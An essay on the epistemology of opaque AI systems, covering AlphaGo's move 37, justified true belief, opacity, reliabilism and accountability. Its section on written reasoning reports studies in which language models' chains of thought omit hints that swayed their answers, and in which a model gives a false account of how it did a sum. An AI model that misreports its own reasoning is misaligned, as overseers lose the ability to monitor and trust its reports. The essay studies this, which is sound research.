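# Can AI systems whose reasoning no one can follow produce knowledge, and who answers for what they claim?

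## The question and the notions it depends on

Epistemology is the part of philosophy that studies what knowledge is, who can have it, and what entitles someone to claim it. Philosophers have mostly considered human knowers. AI systems now give correct answers to hard questions, often without reasons that a person can check. It isn't obvious whether those answers are knowledge, whose knowledge they would be, or who is responsible for them. People who discuss the problem often cite a single move in the board game Go.

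In March 2016 AlphaGo, a Go program from Google DeepMind, won four of five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, a South Korean professional with 18 world titles. On move 37 of the second game, which it won, AlphaGo placed a stone beside one of Lee's. The pattern was familiar, but players normally try it closer to the edge of the board. The commentator Michael Redmond, a Go master, thought someone had transmitted the move wrongly, according to *Stonefight at the Goke Corral* (2016), a post on a computer science blog during the match. Lee left his chair with his clock running and used more than 15 of his remaining 95 minutes before he replied. Google estimated from its own data that the chance of a human playing the move was 1 in 10,000.

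Sources disagree about how much the move contributed to AlphaGo's win. In *From games to biology and beyond*, a look back after ten years, DeepMind chief Hassabis (2026) calls it "decisive" because the stone was exactly where AlphaGo needed it a hundred or so moves later. The blog post gives the move less credit. Expert commentary had Lee ahead for several stretches afterwards, so in analytical terms the move did not win the game, but it did shake Lee, who later had to play on one-minute grace periods and seemed to stumble for lack of time. The main developer of KataGo, a later Go program, is more skeptical in an online discussion, *What was so great about Move 37?*. He writes that, in analysis by today's stronger programs, the evaluation of the position hardly changes around the move, Lee's reply was fine, and AlphaGo had other moves about as good. KataGo's analysis in AI Sensei's *AlphaGo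 vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) does choose exactly the same move, after one other exchange. The move was therefore good, but it probably helped AlphaGo most by unsettling Lee and using up his time.

A move in Go is neither true nor false. It can be legal or illegal, strong or weak, but a player who makes it has not said anything about the world, and it would be odd to ask for the evidence behind it. Performing well is one thing and making a claim is another. AlphaGo did also produce something closer to a claim. Google DeepMind describes two neural networks, a "policy network" that selects the next move and a "value network" that predicts the winner. The second one's output is a probability that a given position leads to a win, as Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Player* explains, and a probability can be accurate or inaccurate. (One game won't settle which. If the program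 gives Black a 70 percent chance and Black loses, the estimate may still have been sound, and the way to find out is to look at many such positions and see whether Black wins about 70 percent of them.)

People also make claims about the game, and these can conflict with the program's. The commentators saw the lead change hands, but AlphaGo's evaluation reportedly showed a steady advantage in the closing phase. *Stonefight at the Goke Corral* asks whom anyone could consult, other than AlphaGo, to check the commentators. Winning the game didn't answer that, because the question is who knew what the position was worth, and answering it requires some account of knowledge.

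### Justified true belief

Much of the modern discussion starts from an analysis with three conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001) goes through in turn. Let S be a person and P any statement. S knows that P if and only if:

1. P is true;
2. S believes that P;
3. S is justified in believing that P.

The first condition, truth, is the least controversial. Eighty-four is not a prime number, so nobody can know that it is, however sure they feel. Truth in this sense doesn't depend on whether anyone can show it, so a tossed coin that nobody ever looks at has still landed heads or tails.

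Believing something here means having settled the matter in one's own mind, rather than just leaning one way. A few philosophers doubt that knowledge requires belief. In an example from Colin Radford, Albert takes a history quiz, thinks he is guessing, and correctly answers that Queen Elizabeth died in 1603. He also gets most of the other questions right, so this is hardly luck; he must have learned the dates once and retained them. Radford concluded that Albert knows the date without believing it. His critics answer either that Albert tacitly believes it or that he is too unsure to know it. The dispute matters for any machine that gives right answers when it is unclear whether the machine believes anything.

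Justification is whatever makes a belief well grounded rather than a lucky guess. Someone convinced for no reason that a tossed coin will land tails does not know that it will, even if it does. Plato's *Theaetetus* has a case more relevant to fluent AI systems, in which a lawyer uses sophistry to persuade a jury of something that happens to be true, but the jurors still don't know it. For justification, philosophers do not usually require the believer to have argued for the belief. Most people know that five plus five is ten but would struggle to defend it.

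This analysis is usually called "traditional", a somewhat misleading label, since it was mainly its twentieth-century critics who spelled it out. There may also be a looser sense of "know" that skips the third condition. A teacher who asks how many students know that Vienna is the capital of Austria may only want to count those who have the right answer. Arguments over whether a machine "knows" something can stall when one side uses the loose sense and the other the strict one.

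The best-known attack on the analysis, Gettier's *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* (1963), begins with two assumptions. A person can be justified in believing something false, and a person who is justified in believing one thing and correctly deduces another from it is justified in believing that too. Gettier then imagines that Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The company's president has assured Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith deduces that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. But Smith himself will get the job, and he happens to have ten coins in his own pocket without knowing it. His belief is true and justified, but it isn't knowledge, because he based it on the coins in Jones's pocket and it is true because of the coins in his own.

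Such cases are far older than Gettier. Around 770, the Indian philosopher Dharmottara described people who hurry towards a mirage and find real water there under a rock. Nearly all epistemologists now accept that justified true belief can fall short of knowledge, though most still think knowledge requires justification, truth and belief. No revised analysis has won wide agreement, and some philosophers have stopped looking for one.

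Philosophers have also long disagreed about what justification consists of. Internalists hold that what justifies a belief must be accessible to the believer or, in another version, must lie wholly in the believer's own mental states. Externalists deny this and allow facts outside the believer to count. Process reliabilists, for example, are externalists who think justification depends on whether the process that produced the belief tends to yield true beliefs.

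Two drivers glance at their fuel gauges. Both gauges read half full, and both tanks are half full. The first gauge works, but the second stuck months ago and happens to match the tank today. Neither driver has any reason for suspicion. An internalist will call the two drivers equally justified, since they have the same evidence. A reliabilist will say that only the first is justified, because only her belief comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. They can still agree that the second driver doesn't know how much fuel he has, since the internalist can say that his belief, like Smith's, is justified and true but isn't knowledge. The same disagreement arises when someone relies on an AI system whose workings she can't follow. An internalist will ask what reasons she herself has for trusting it, perhaps the system's past record. For an externalist, it may be enough that the system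 is in fact reliable.

### Knowing that, knowing how and understanding why

All of this concerns knowing *that* something is so. Knowing *how* to do something seems different, and the British philosopher Gilbert Ryle argued in the 1940s that it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* sets out his reasons. One is that a stupid player would not become clever merely by being told truths, however many. Another is that if acting intelligently always required considering some truth first, nobody would ever get to act. Considering a truth can itself be done intelligently or stupidly, so doing it intelligently would require considering another truth first, and so on without end.

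Ryle's opponents, the intellectualists, think that knowing how is a kind of knowing that. They reply to the regress objection that people often use what they know without considering it, as when someone leaving a room turns the doorknob and pushes. The other objection is harder for them to answer. A beginner whose instructor points to a swimmer and says, truly, "that is a way you could swim" has learned a fact about how to swim but might still be unable to do it. Many intellectualists answer that knowing how means having the fact in a practical form that guides action, and that the beginner doesn't have it in that form. Critics find this obscure, or suspect that having a fact in a "practical form" just means having the know-how.

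AlphaGo's training resembled practice more than instruction. According to Hassabis, it learned from games between human experts and then played hundreds of thousands of games against itself, which reinforced the winning strategies. If AlphaGo has any kind of knowledge, the most natural description is know-how, though many people would hesitate to credit it with even that.

Understanding something means grasping why it is so and how its parts depend on one another, beyond knowing that it is so. A person can know that it is raining by opening her eyes, while knowing next to nothing about why it is raining or when it will stop. Understanding takes connections, even in small matters. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021), to understand why the coffee spilled is to connect the spill with the knee that jolted the table. On one prominent view, which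 Grimm, in *Understanding as Knowledge of Causes*, traces back at least to Aristotle, someone who knows that an eclipse occurred comes to understand why it occurred by learning its cause. Other philosophers widen this to dependence of any sort, or to seeing how one's beliefs about a subject fit together. Whichever account is right, the feeling of having understood is a poor guide to whether one has. The philosopher Henk de Regt argued that the feeling is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding, and conspiracy theories readily produce it.

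Anyone with a copy of KataGo can know that move 37 was good without understanding why. KataGo's developer says in *What was so great about Move 37?* that the possible continuations are not complicated, and that the hard part is judging whether the resulting positions will pay off over the next 50 to 100 moves. He doubts that anyone could explain that judgement in words in a practical way, and he thinks that where today's professionals have changed their intuitions, they did so mostly by practising with and against programs. The process behind such a judgement is epistemically opaque to a person, meaning that she does not know all the elements of it that bear on whether its result is justified.

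### Who knows?

The question of whether AI systems can "produce knowledge" contains at least three questions that are easily confused. Does the system itself know? Does the person who relies on it know? Does a community, such as a science or a profession, know?

The example of a fuel gauge shows that the answers can differ. Ana belongs to a club whose members share a car. She looks at the gauge, which works, sees that the tank is half full, and tells nobody. The gauge doesn't know anything, because it has no beliefs. Ana knows how full the tank is, but the club doesn't, at least in any sense that would help its other members. The next day she writes the level in the club's logbook, and now one could reasonably say that the club knows, since any member can look it up. But Ben, who takes the car without checking the logbook or the gauge, doesn't know. If a program that replies in full sentences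 replaces the gauge, it is harder to say that the program has no beliefs, but the questions about Ana, Ben and the club stay much the same.

The question about the person has long been asked about those who rely on human experts. Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, considers a layman who believes something on an expert's word. The layman has not done the inquiry that supports the belief and could not do it, and he cannot assess the expert's evidence or perhaps even understand it. Hardwig thinks the belief can still be rational if the layman has good reasons to believe that the expert has good reasons for it. Otherwise, he argues, we would have to call a very large share of the beliefs in any complex culture irrational, and call people less rational the more their culture finds out. But he adds that the layman's evidence is about the expert and does not strengthen the case for the claim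 itself, so a chain of people trusting people has to end with someone who has the evidence for the claim. When the chain ends with a machine, it is not clear whether anyone has that evidence.

In a scientific community, the evidence for a result may be spread among many researchers, with no one holding all of it. We could then say that only the group knows the result, or that each member knows it partly on trust. Uygun Tunç (2023), in *The subject of knowledge in collaborative science*, proposes an account on which individual experts can know what a collaboration has produced without relying only on their colleagues' word. Popper (1968), in *Epistemology Without a Knowing Subject*, held instead that knowledge can exist without a knower. He assigned the contents of thought to a "third world", separate from physical objects and mental states. On his view, what is in the logbook could be objective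 knowledge even if no member ever opens it.

### Who answers for it?

None of these three questions settles who has to answer for a claim. Being epistemically accountable for a claim means having to give its grounds when others demand them, and bearing consequences if those grounds were bad. Suppose Ana tells her passengers, before a long empty stretch of road, that there is enough fuel. They can ask how she knows, and she can point to the gauge and the car's last service. If she had ignored a warning that the gauge was faulty, she would be accountable for that even if the tank turned out to be full. If the gauge failed that morning without any sign, her claim was false but her grounds were decent, and the complaint may belong with the garage or the manufacturer.

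Someone can know that a claim is true even when it is unsettled who must give the grounds for it. AI systems make this question harder to settle. A person who passes on a system's output may be able to say only that the system produced it. The company that built the system may have general test results for it but be unable to say why it gave that particular answer.

Nobody needs to answer for move 37 in this way, since a move is not a claim. But Hassabis did make a claim when he said the move was decisive, and a doubter can ask him for his grounds. The doubter can also download KataGo and check, but that means consulting another program, and its developer suspects that no one could usefully explain in words why it favors the move.

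## What it means that a system's reasoning cannot be inspected

Anyone who downloads KataGo has the whole program, including every number its training produced. She still can't work out from those numbers, in any form she could follow, why it favors move 37. A person can therefore have full access to a system and still be unable to inspect its reasoning, so the question is what she lacks.

Most philosophers start from a definition in Humphreys's *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2009): "A process is epistemically opaque relative to a cognitive agent X at time ..." In philosophy, "just in case" means "if and only if".

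On this definition, a process is opaque to a particular person at a particular time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013) gives the example of bookbinding, which is opaque to most people. It is presumably not opaque to bookbinders. The time matters because people learn and forget, and developers replace one version of a system with another. The relevant elements of a process are those that affect whether its result is justified. For Ana's fuel gauge, it matters whether the float in the tank moves freely, but not what color the needle is. Humphreys gives no general list of relevant elements because they depend on the kind of process. Two mathematicians may disagree even about a single proof, when one needs to see a step that the other considers too trivial to include.

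The word "all" makes opacity very common. A driver who doesn't know one relevant detail about her gauge faces an opaque process, and so does nearly everyone with nearly every device. The philosopher Ramón Alvarado has objected that calling a technology opaque in this sense doesn't distinguish it from other technologies. Humphreys also has a stronger notion, in which a process is *essentially* opaque to X if X's nature makes it impossible for X to know all the relevant elements. He thinks most computer simulations are essentially opaque to human beings because they take so many steps so quickly that no person or group could go through them.

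Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, rewrite the definition entirely in terms of justification. They treat the process as an argument whose steps lead to the result. The process is opaque to X at a given time if X "doesn't have access to and can't survey all of the steps of the justification". X has access to a step if X can look at it. Surveying the steps means checking them, which is possible only if there are finitely many and checking them takes a finite time (for a human being, a manageable one). A programmer who knows a processor's circuits and writes a machine-code program that prints "hello world" can justify every step, so the process isn't opaque to her.

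Durán and Formanek say that a person with full access to a process may still be unable to check its steps, so they clearly don't intend the "and" in this definition to be read literally. Read that way, it would mean that a process stops being opaque as soon as someone gets a complete printout, even one that is far too long to check. For AI systems, the difficulty of checking is what matters, because people can often look at everything but check very little of it. Durán and Formanek still think belief in the results can be justified by outside evidence that the computation is reliable, a view called computational reliabilism.

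Opacity also comes in degrees. It is weak if only non-experts face it, and strong if every human does and no available method can remove it. For example, a bank's customer may not know why a system rejected her credit card application, though the bank could easily find out. Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity in AI*, calls this "shallow" opacity. He reserves "deep" opacity for systems that even experts cannot possibly understand, and places between the two the ordinary "black box", which experts don't understand but perhaps could. Strong opacity depends on which methods exist, so a better method can end it, but no method could end essential opacity, because it comes from the nature of human beings.

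### Where the opacity comes from

In a widely cited 2016 paper, Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity. A company or government may keep a system secret. The people looking at it may lack the training to read it. Or machine learning, which works by mathematical optimization over a huge number of dimensions, may not match the way humans reason. Disclosure addresses secrecy, and some laws try to force it by giving people a right to an explanation. Education or a hired expert can make up for a lack of training, but neither this nor disclosure does much about the mismatch.

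A model's size is a further obstacle. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, point out that someone with the skills to understand a model may still be unable to because it has too many connections, and that developers may retrain it within weeks, before she has finished. They also argue that large neural networks are opaque in principle, because these systems determine part of their own programs without a human necessarily overseeing it. That conclusion doesn't seem to follow, since someone could still work out a rule afterwards even if nobody watched the network acquire it.

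A few developers keep nothing about their models secret. The research institute Ai2 publishes the training data, the code and all the weights (the numbers that training adjusts) of its OLMo models. One of the small models has about seven billion weights. Reading them aloud at one per second would take more than 220 years and would teach the listener little about how the model reasons.

Creel's *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* uses the example of the perceptron, a neural network design from the 1950s. A very small perceptron has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each of which is 0 or 1. It multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results. If w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is greater than a threshold θ, the output is 1, and otherwise it is 0. If both weights are 1 and the threshold is 1.5, the sum exceeds the threshold only when both inputs are 1, so the perceptron computes "and". With the same weights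 and a threshold of 0.5, it computes "or". Anyone who sees the two weights and the threshold can say what the perceptron does and why it gave a particular output.

A modern network does much the same kind of arithmetic in many layers, but nobody has a word like "and" for what most of its parts do together. Creel notes that someone with the weights and an image could in principle trace every neuron's response through to the final classification. The trace would prove that the output follows from the weights and the image, but the observer still wouldn't know why the network classified this image correctly, or how much each neuron contributed.

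Creel distinguishes three kinds of knowledge about a computation. Functional transparency is knowledge of which algorithm the system follows, structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out that algorithm, and run transparency is knowledge of what happened on one occasion, including the hardware and the input data. A person can have any of these without the others. For example, cosmic rays sometimes flip bits in the computers of balloon-borne telescopes, and someone who understood the algorithm and the code perfectly would still miss the error. Neural networks lack functional transparency, because their programmers know the learning algorithm they chose but not the algorithm the network learned.

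In a 2004 passage quoted in Durán's *Against epistemic transparency in algorithmic science*, Humphreys called the need for computational speed the root cause of opacity, and suggested that a process would become transparent if it were slow enough for a human to examine each step. Creel disagrees. She says that even the simplest sum on a modern computer runs too fast to follow, yet anyone can understand it immediately afterwards from the code and the logs. And a person who checked every step of a complex program might still not see how the steps together produce the result. Creel seems right about this, and Humphreys later named the way some deep networks represent things as an important source of their opacity.

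### Whether written reasoning removes the opacity

Many language models now produce a "chain of thought" before they answer, a text that seems to work through the problem in ordinary words. Researchers call this text faithful if it reports what actually led to the answer. A reader could follow the reasoning in a faithful text without examining the model's weights. To test for faithfulness, researchers usually add something to the question that changes the answer, then check whether the text mentions it.

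Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested whether 12 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, acknowledged hints that changed their answers. The test used 498 multiple-choice questions, 198 of them in graduate-level science, and six kinds of hint, such as a suggestion from the user, a detail in the metadata, or information that it would be unethical to use. Over 41,832 runs, hints changed a model's answer 10,276 times. Young checked whether the reasoning in those cases acknowledged the hint, using pattern matching and then a panel of three language models as judges. The acknowledgment rate ranged from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training predicted the rate better than its size did. The rate also varied with the type of hint. It was 35.5 percent for hints that appealed to consistency and 53.9 percent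 for sycophancy hints, which invite the model to agree with someone.

Most users see less than Young did, because they read the answer and skip the thinking before it. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) looks at the two texts separately, in 10,506 cases where a hint had influenced the answer:

| Where the hint appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| In the thinking and the answer | 32.4% |
| In the thinking only | 55.4% |
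| In the answer only | 0.5% |
| In neither | 11.8% |

Someone who read only the answers would have missed the hint about two times in three. These counts rely on keywords, though, so a text that mentioned a hint only to dismiss it might count as acknowledging it. Young found a similar gap and takes it to suggest that models recognize a hint's influence and then suppress the fact. Keyword counts aren't enough to establish suppression, because an answer is usually a short summary that leaves out most of what came before it.

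The exact rates are also uncertain because they depend on the method of classification. When Young applied three methods to the same 10,276 cases, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points, and for sycophancy hints some of the methods agreed barely more often than chance. This is a serious weakness in the measurement, but the variation is too small to explain a difference between 40 and 90 percent.

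Results from 2025 are mixed. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) reports that reasoning models, which developers train to think at length before answering, mention such cues significantly more often than other models do. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) examined settings more natural than tests with planted hints and, as Young summarizes it, also found frequent unfaithfulness. The oddest result Young mentions is from Cornish and Rogers, who gave DeepSeek-R1 445 logic puzzles. The model acknowledged 94.6 percent of harmful hints and fewer than 2 percent of helpful ones. If that holds more widely, written reasoning is least informative when a hint helped the model, and readers will think the model solved the problem alone.

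The written reasoning can still be useful. Some researchers argue that it can help people monitor a model even when it is not a faithful record. A reader who wants to know whether an answer is right may not need to know what caused it. If the text contains a valid argument from premises she can check, she has good grounds for the conclusion, even if the model would have given the same answer without the argument. An unfaithful text does more harm when she can't check the reasons and trusts them because the answer turned out well.

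An experiment by Chacón Sartori (2026), in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, shows that a language model can recommend a change that works and be wrong about why. He had a model tune a compiler, the program that turns source code into machine instructions. In each round the model recommended a change and explained why it should work, and he compared both with measurements. The recommendations succeeded 72 percent of the time, but only 41 percent of the explanations matched the measurements. In one case the model said the change would reduce "cache misses", which occur when a processor fails to find data in its fast memory. The code ran at most 1.3 percent faster, but the rate of cache misses stayed at about 22.2 percent.

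Chacón Sartori then ran a similar experiment on the settings for training a neural network, where the model could observe much more of the process. This time 90 percent of the explanations matched the measurements, but only 60 percent of the recommendations helped. In one case, the model correctly diagnosed unstable training, but the error rose from 0.77 to 1.17 after it proposed a remedy. He estimates that the figures for the explanations could be off by 10 to 15 percentage points, and the two tasks differ in more ways than how much the model could observe. Still, someone who judged the compiler explanations by whether the recommendations worked would have believed many false ones.

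### How far researchers can see inside

A system's reasoning can become less opaque, as research on chess has shown. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, learned the game entirely by playing against itself. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Lisa Schut and colleagues describe how they extracted concepts from AlphaZero and taught them to four top grandmasters.

When AlphaZero evaluates a position, its network produces long lists of numbers. The researchers treated a concept as a direction in the space of such lists, so that positions where the concept applies lie further along it. They looked for directions that separated, for instance, the line of play AlphaZero chose from inferior lines it had considered. They kept only concepts that were new, meaning that AlphaZero's games reflected them better than human games did, and teachable, meaning that another network that lacked the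 concept could learn it from example positions. Finally, the four grandmasters tried to solve puzzles built around the concepts and studied AlphaZero's solutions, and all four did better on new puzzles about the same concepts.

The study had only four players, and practice alone may account for some of their gain. Still, it is evidence that people can learn some of what a network has taught itself. The researchers recovered some concepts but not the whole of AlphaZero's judgement, and the grandmasters learned more from examples than from any stated rule, much as Go professionals have learned from programs like KataGo.

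LIME, a 2016 method that Creel discusses, explains a single output of an opaque classifier, such as a diagnosis of flu, by fitting a much simpler model to the classifier's behavior in similar cases. A doctor can use it to see which symptoms weighed most in that diagnosis. But LIME constructs the reasons it gives from outside the classifier, which never contained them in that form, and they hold only for cases close to the one being explained.

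Some newer work traces the computation itself. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how the model Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out the last digit. But when the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described carrying the one, as taught in school. The traced pathways showed that this explanation was wrong. The researchers also reported that their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

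Durán doubts that explanations of this kind can justify belief in an output. If a second program has to explain the first, he argues, we need grounds for trusting the second, which may require a third. If the explanation comes from the opaque system itself, the justification is circular. He illustrates this circularity with saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that most affected a classification. In an example from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, a picture of a husky yields much the same map for "husky" as for "flute", so the map gives no reason to believe one label over the other.

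This is a good argument against accepting an explanation because it looks sensible. It has less force when the explanation makes a prediction that someone can test without trusting the tool. If a change speeds up code by reducing cache misses, the number of misses should fall, and Chacón Sartori could see that it hadn't. It is harder to tell whether an explanation is complete. A researcher who has correctly identified one thing that affects a network's output may have missed another that will matter on a different input. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alvarado thinks opacity matters most when someone is trying to find out how a system fails, and a partial explanation can be of little use there.

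### Whether human experts are any less opaque

Nobody can inspect the reasoning of a human expert either. A patient trusts a radiologist without examining her neurons, and if he asks why she thinks a shadow is harmless, she gives an account produced after the fact, which can be wrong even when it is sincere. Chacón Sartori cites 1977 work by the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson, whose subjects explained their preference for one item over another with plausible reasons that did not reflect how they had chosen. Müller remarks that people are not very good at explaining themselves, and he points to Zerilli and colleagues, who argued in 2019 that critics of opaque AI apply a double standard.

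The comparison holds for the causes of a judgement. If opacity alone disqualified a source, people would have to give up most of what they believe on expert authority, the conclusion Hardwig wanted to avoid. Some defenders of human judgement even rely on its opacity. Wood and Rebera want soldiers and doctors to handle opaque systems with practical judgement, which they describe as a sensitivity to situations that nobody can write down as rules. That may be good advice, but it can't be justified by claiming that only the human's reasoning can be inspected.

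The comparison fails when it comes to errors, because people have long experience of how other people go wrong. They know that experts get tired and that some protect their reputations, and they can usually assume that a doctor who diagnoses rare diseases will also recognize a cold. Applying such assumptions to a machine is risky. Chacón Sartori cites his own work, in which language models' coding errors differ systematically from human ones. So someone who has watched a model succeed at hard tasks knows less about how it is likely to fail than she would about a colleague with the same record.

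In another respect the machine is easier to investigate. Young could ask the same model the same question with and without each hint, starting fresh each time. Nobody can do that with a radiologist, who remembers the last scan and the last question. Researchers can also change a number inside a network and see what happens to the output, which they can't do to a person. But people can ask the radiologist for her reasons again next month, in front of colleagues who have seen the same scan, and she risks her reputation if she made them up.

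## Whether a record of reliability is enough to justify belief

A patient can't inspect the reasoning of a radiologist or of a machine, but he can ask how often each has been right. Many people who rely on opaque systems ask only that. In *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough*, Smart, James and colleagues (2020) think that the wide adoption of machine learning already reflects reliabilism, whether or not users have heard of the theory. Under reliabilism, nobody needs to know how a system reaches its outputs to be justified in believing them, as long as they are usually true.

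The American philosopher Alvin Goldman set out process reliabilism in 1979. In its simplest version, a belief is justified if and only if a reliable process produced it. Goldman began with examples. Nearly everyone would call beliefs justified when they come from sight, memory or good reasoning, which are mostly right, but hardly anyone would say the same of beliefs that come from wishful thinking, guesswork or hasty generalization, which are often wrong. Beddor (2026), in *Reliabilism and its Rivals*, accepts this pattern but points out that an internalist can explain it too, because sight and good reasoning also tend to give people good evidence.

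Goldman did not say exactly how often a process must be right, because he thought the ordinary notion of justification was too vague to settle it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008), the rate can be below 100 percent but presumably must be well above 50. So if 98 percent is high enough, and a program misreads one scan in fifty, a doctor who believes its readings is justified all fifty times, including the time it is wrong.

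Inference needed a separate rule, because good reasoning can still lead to false conclusions if the premises are false. Goldman counted an inferred conclusion as justified only if the premises were justified and the inference was *conditionally* reliable, meaning that it usually gives true conclusions from true premises. Much software depends on its inputs in the same way. A program that reads scans very well will still mislead a doctor who has loaded the wrong patient's scan.

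Goldman also allowed for counterevidence. Suppose a doctor believes a correct verdict from a reliable program, and a technician then tells her, wrongly, that the program has been faulty. If she ignores him, most people would say that her belief is no longer justified, though the program is as reliable as before. Goldman therefore required that nothing "defeat" the belief. Reliabilists still disagree about how to define defeat without relying on the notion of good evidence, which they had hoped to avoid.

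### Norman, Truetemp and the chick sexers

In 1980 Laurence BonJour described a clairvoyant called Norman. Norman's hunches are always right, but he has never checked them, and he has no evidence for or against anyone having such a power. One day he has a hunch that the US president is in New York, and he believes it. A reliable process produced the belief, so a simple reliabilist has to call it justified. BonJour thinks it is plainly irrational. If Norman believes that he is clairvoyant, he has no reason to. If he doesn't believe it, then as far as he can tell he has no way of knowing where the president is, so he should drop the belief.

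In a 1990 thought experiment by Keith Lehrer, a surgeon secretly fits a man called Truetemp with an accurate thermometer and a small computer that turns its readings into thoughts. In Beddor's version, Truetemp leaves the hospital, finds himself thinking that it is exactly 74.5 degrees outside, and believes it without checking. He is right, but he has no idea why, and people can't normally tell the temperature that precisely.

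A person who trusts an opaque system without knowing its record is in a similar position. Priya, for example, downloads an app that names plants from photographs. She has seen no tests of it and has never compared its answers with a field guide, but it is right 98 percent of the time. When the app identifies the tree outside as a hornbeam and she believes it, a simple reliabilist will call her justified, but BonJour presumably won't.

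Goldman himself came to agree that Norman's belief is unjustified. He argued in 1986 that a man with a real clairvoyant power would by now have noticed that his hunches kept turning out right. Norman has noticed no such pattern, which is evidence that he lacks the power, and this defeats his belief. Beddor tests the explanation with Baby Norman, who is just as clairvoyant but too young to have expected any signs of it. When the baby believes by clairvoyance that his father is in the kitchen, Beddor is inclined to call the belief justified. If that is right, whether Priya's belief is justified depends on what else she knows. An adult who has heard that such apps make confident mistakes has a reason for doubt and needs something to set against it. A small child who asks the family's voice assistant about trees may have no such reason.

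Most of this dispute disappears if the believer knows the record. If Norman had written down 200 hunches and checked each one against the next day's newspaper, BonJour would have little to object to. He could treat that record as Norman's reason for believing the next hunch, while Goldman could say that it removed Norman's reason for doubt. They would disagree again if the app's maker had invented its test results and the app were no better than guessing. Priya would then be like the driver with the stuck fuel gauge, and a simple reliabilist would have to say that she was unjustified but blameless. Beddor doubts that "blameless" is enough for such people, who seem to believe just what they should.

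Philosophers interested in knowledge without reasons often cite people who sort newly hatched chicks by sex. Egg producers want only the females, but the chicks look alike to untrained people. Biederman and Shiffrar (1987), in *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, report that experts sort 1,000 chicks an hour with over 98 percent accuracy, looking at each for less than half a second. Many can't say how they decide. Horsey (2002), in *The art of chicken sexing*, passes on one sexer's remark: "There was nothing there but I knew it was a cockerel."

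Real chick sexers are less mysterious than this suggests. People identified the visual cues in the 1920s, and trainers point them out to students. Horsey argues that experts still use particular features even when they seem to see the answer at a glance. Other people can also check their work, because adult feathers reveal a bird's sex at five or six weeks. A farmer who knows nothing about the cues can count the cockerels among the birds he bought as hens. The example therefore supports the view that someone can be justified in trusting judgements that nobody can explain one by one, but not the further view that they can be justified without knowing the record, since both the farmer and the sexer know it.

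### Computational reliabilism

Durán and Formanek adapted Goldman's theory to computer simulations in 2018. In their version, if a person believes a statement about a simulation's results because of a reliable computational process, that person is justified in believing it at that time. *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* (Schmidt and Blatt, 2026) quotes their formal statement.

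Taken alone, this condition would cover someone like Priya, who knows nothing about m. But Durán and Formanek also expect people to give reasons for thinking that m is reliable, and they name four places to look for them:

1. Verification and validation, which means checking that the program computes what its designers intended and comparing its results with the world.
2. Robustness analysis, which means finding out whether a result survives changes in the assumptions behind it.
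3. The history of successful and unsuccessful implementations of the methods it uses.
4. Expert knowledge, including that of the people who built the program and of specialists in its subject.

Schmidt and Blatt call the theory a hybrid of externalism and internalism because it requires reasons. Norman would not meet its standard, but a doctor who has read good validation studies could, without following any step of the computation. The four sources can also count against a system. Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients overdoses because of faults in its software. The developers had tested the software too little, its error messages were cryptic, and it had no backup to catch a failure. Someone who looked could have seen all of this without tracing how the machine calculated any dose.

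*Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) extends the theory to machine learning. On this account, a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if and only if a reliable algorithm produced it, meaning one that gives true outputs most of the time. Durán regards reliability as a propensity and not merely a track record. A well-made thermometer is reliable before anyone has used it, and ten correct guesses in a row don't make a program reliable. The track record is only one kind of evidence for the propensity. Durán calls such evidence reliability indicators and groups it into three types: the algorithm's technical performance, its basis in scientific concepts and expertise, and the debates and tests through which a community comes to accept or reject it.

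Durán illustrates why good performance isn't enough with a neural network that the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 to tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces, using over 1,850 ID photographs. The network scored 0.954 on a standard measure of how well a classifier separates two groups, which Durán reads as about 95 percent correct. When Wu and Zhang retrained it with randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48 percent, so it had presumably found some real difference between the two original sets of pictures. Durán still calls it unreliable, because who counts as a criminal depends on laws and social conditions, and Wu and Zhang had not connected the shape of a person's mouth to either.

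Nobody should believe that network's verdicts, but Durán's definition doesn't seem to rule them out. If a reliable algorithm is one whose outputs are mostly true, this one was reliable for those photographs. He could answer that its accuracy would collapse on a larger and more varied set of people, as he suspects, and that the missing science is a warning of this. Or he could make a basis in accepted science part of what "reliable" means. But then reliability would depend on more than how often a system is right, and the theory would be less useful for systems that succeed where no science yet explains how. The first answer seems better.

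### Lottery tickets and buses

Even a rate that is certain to hold may not be enough. Someone has one ticket in a fair lottery with a million tickets. The draw has taken place, but she hasn't heard the result. The chance that her ticket lost is 99.9999 percent, which is better than any doctor's record, yet most philosophers would deny that she knows it lost. And if the odds justify her in believing that her own ticket lost, they also justify the same belief about every other ticket. Together, these beliefs imply that no ticket won, which contradicts her knowledge that one did.

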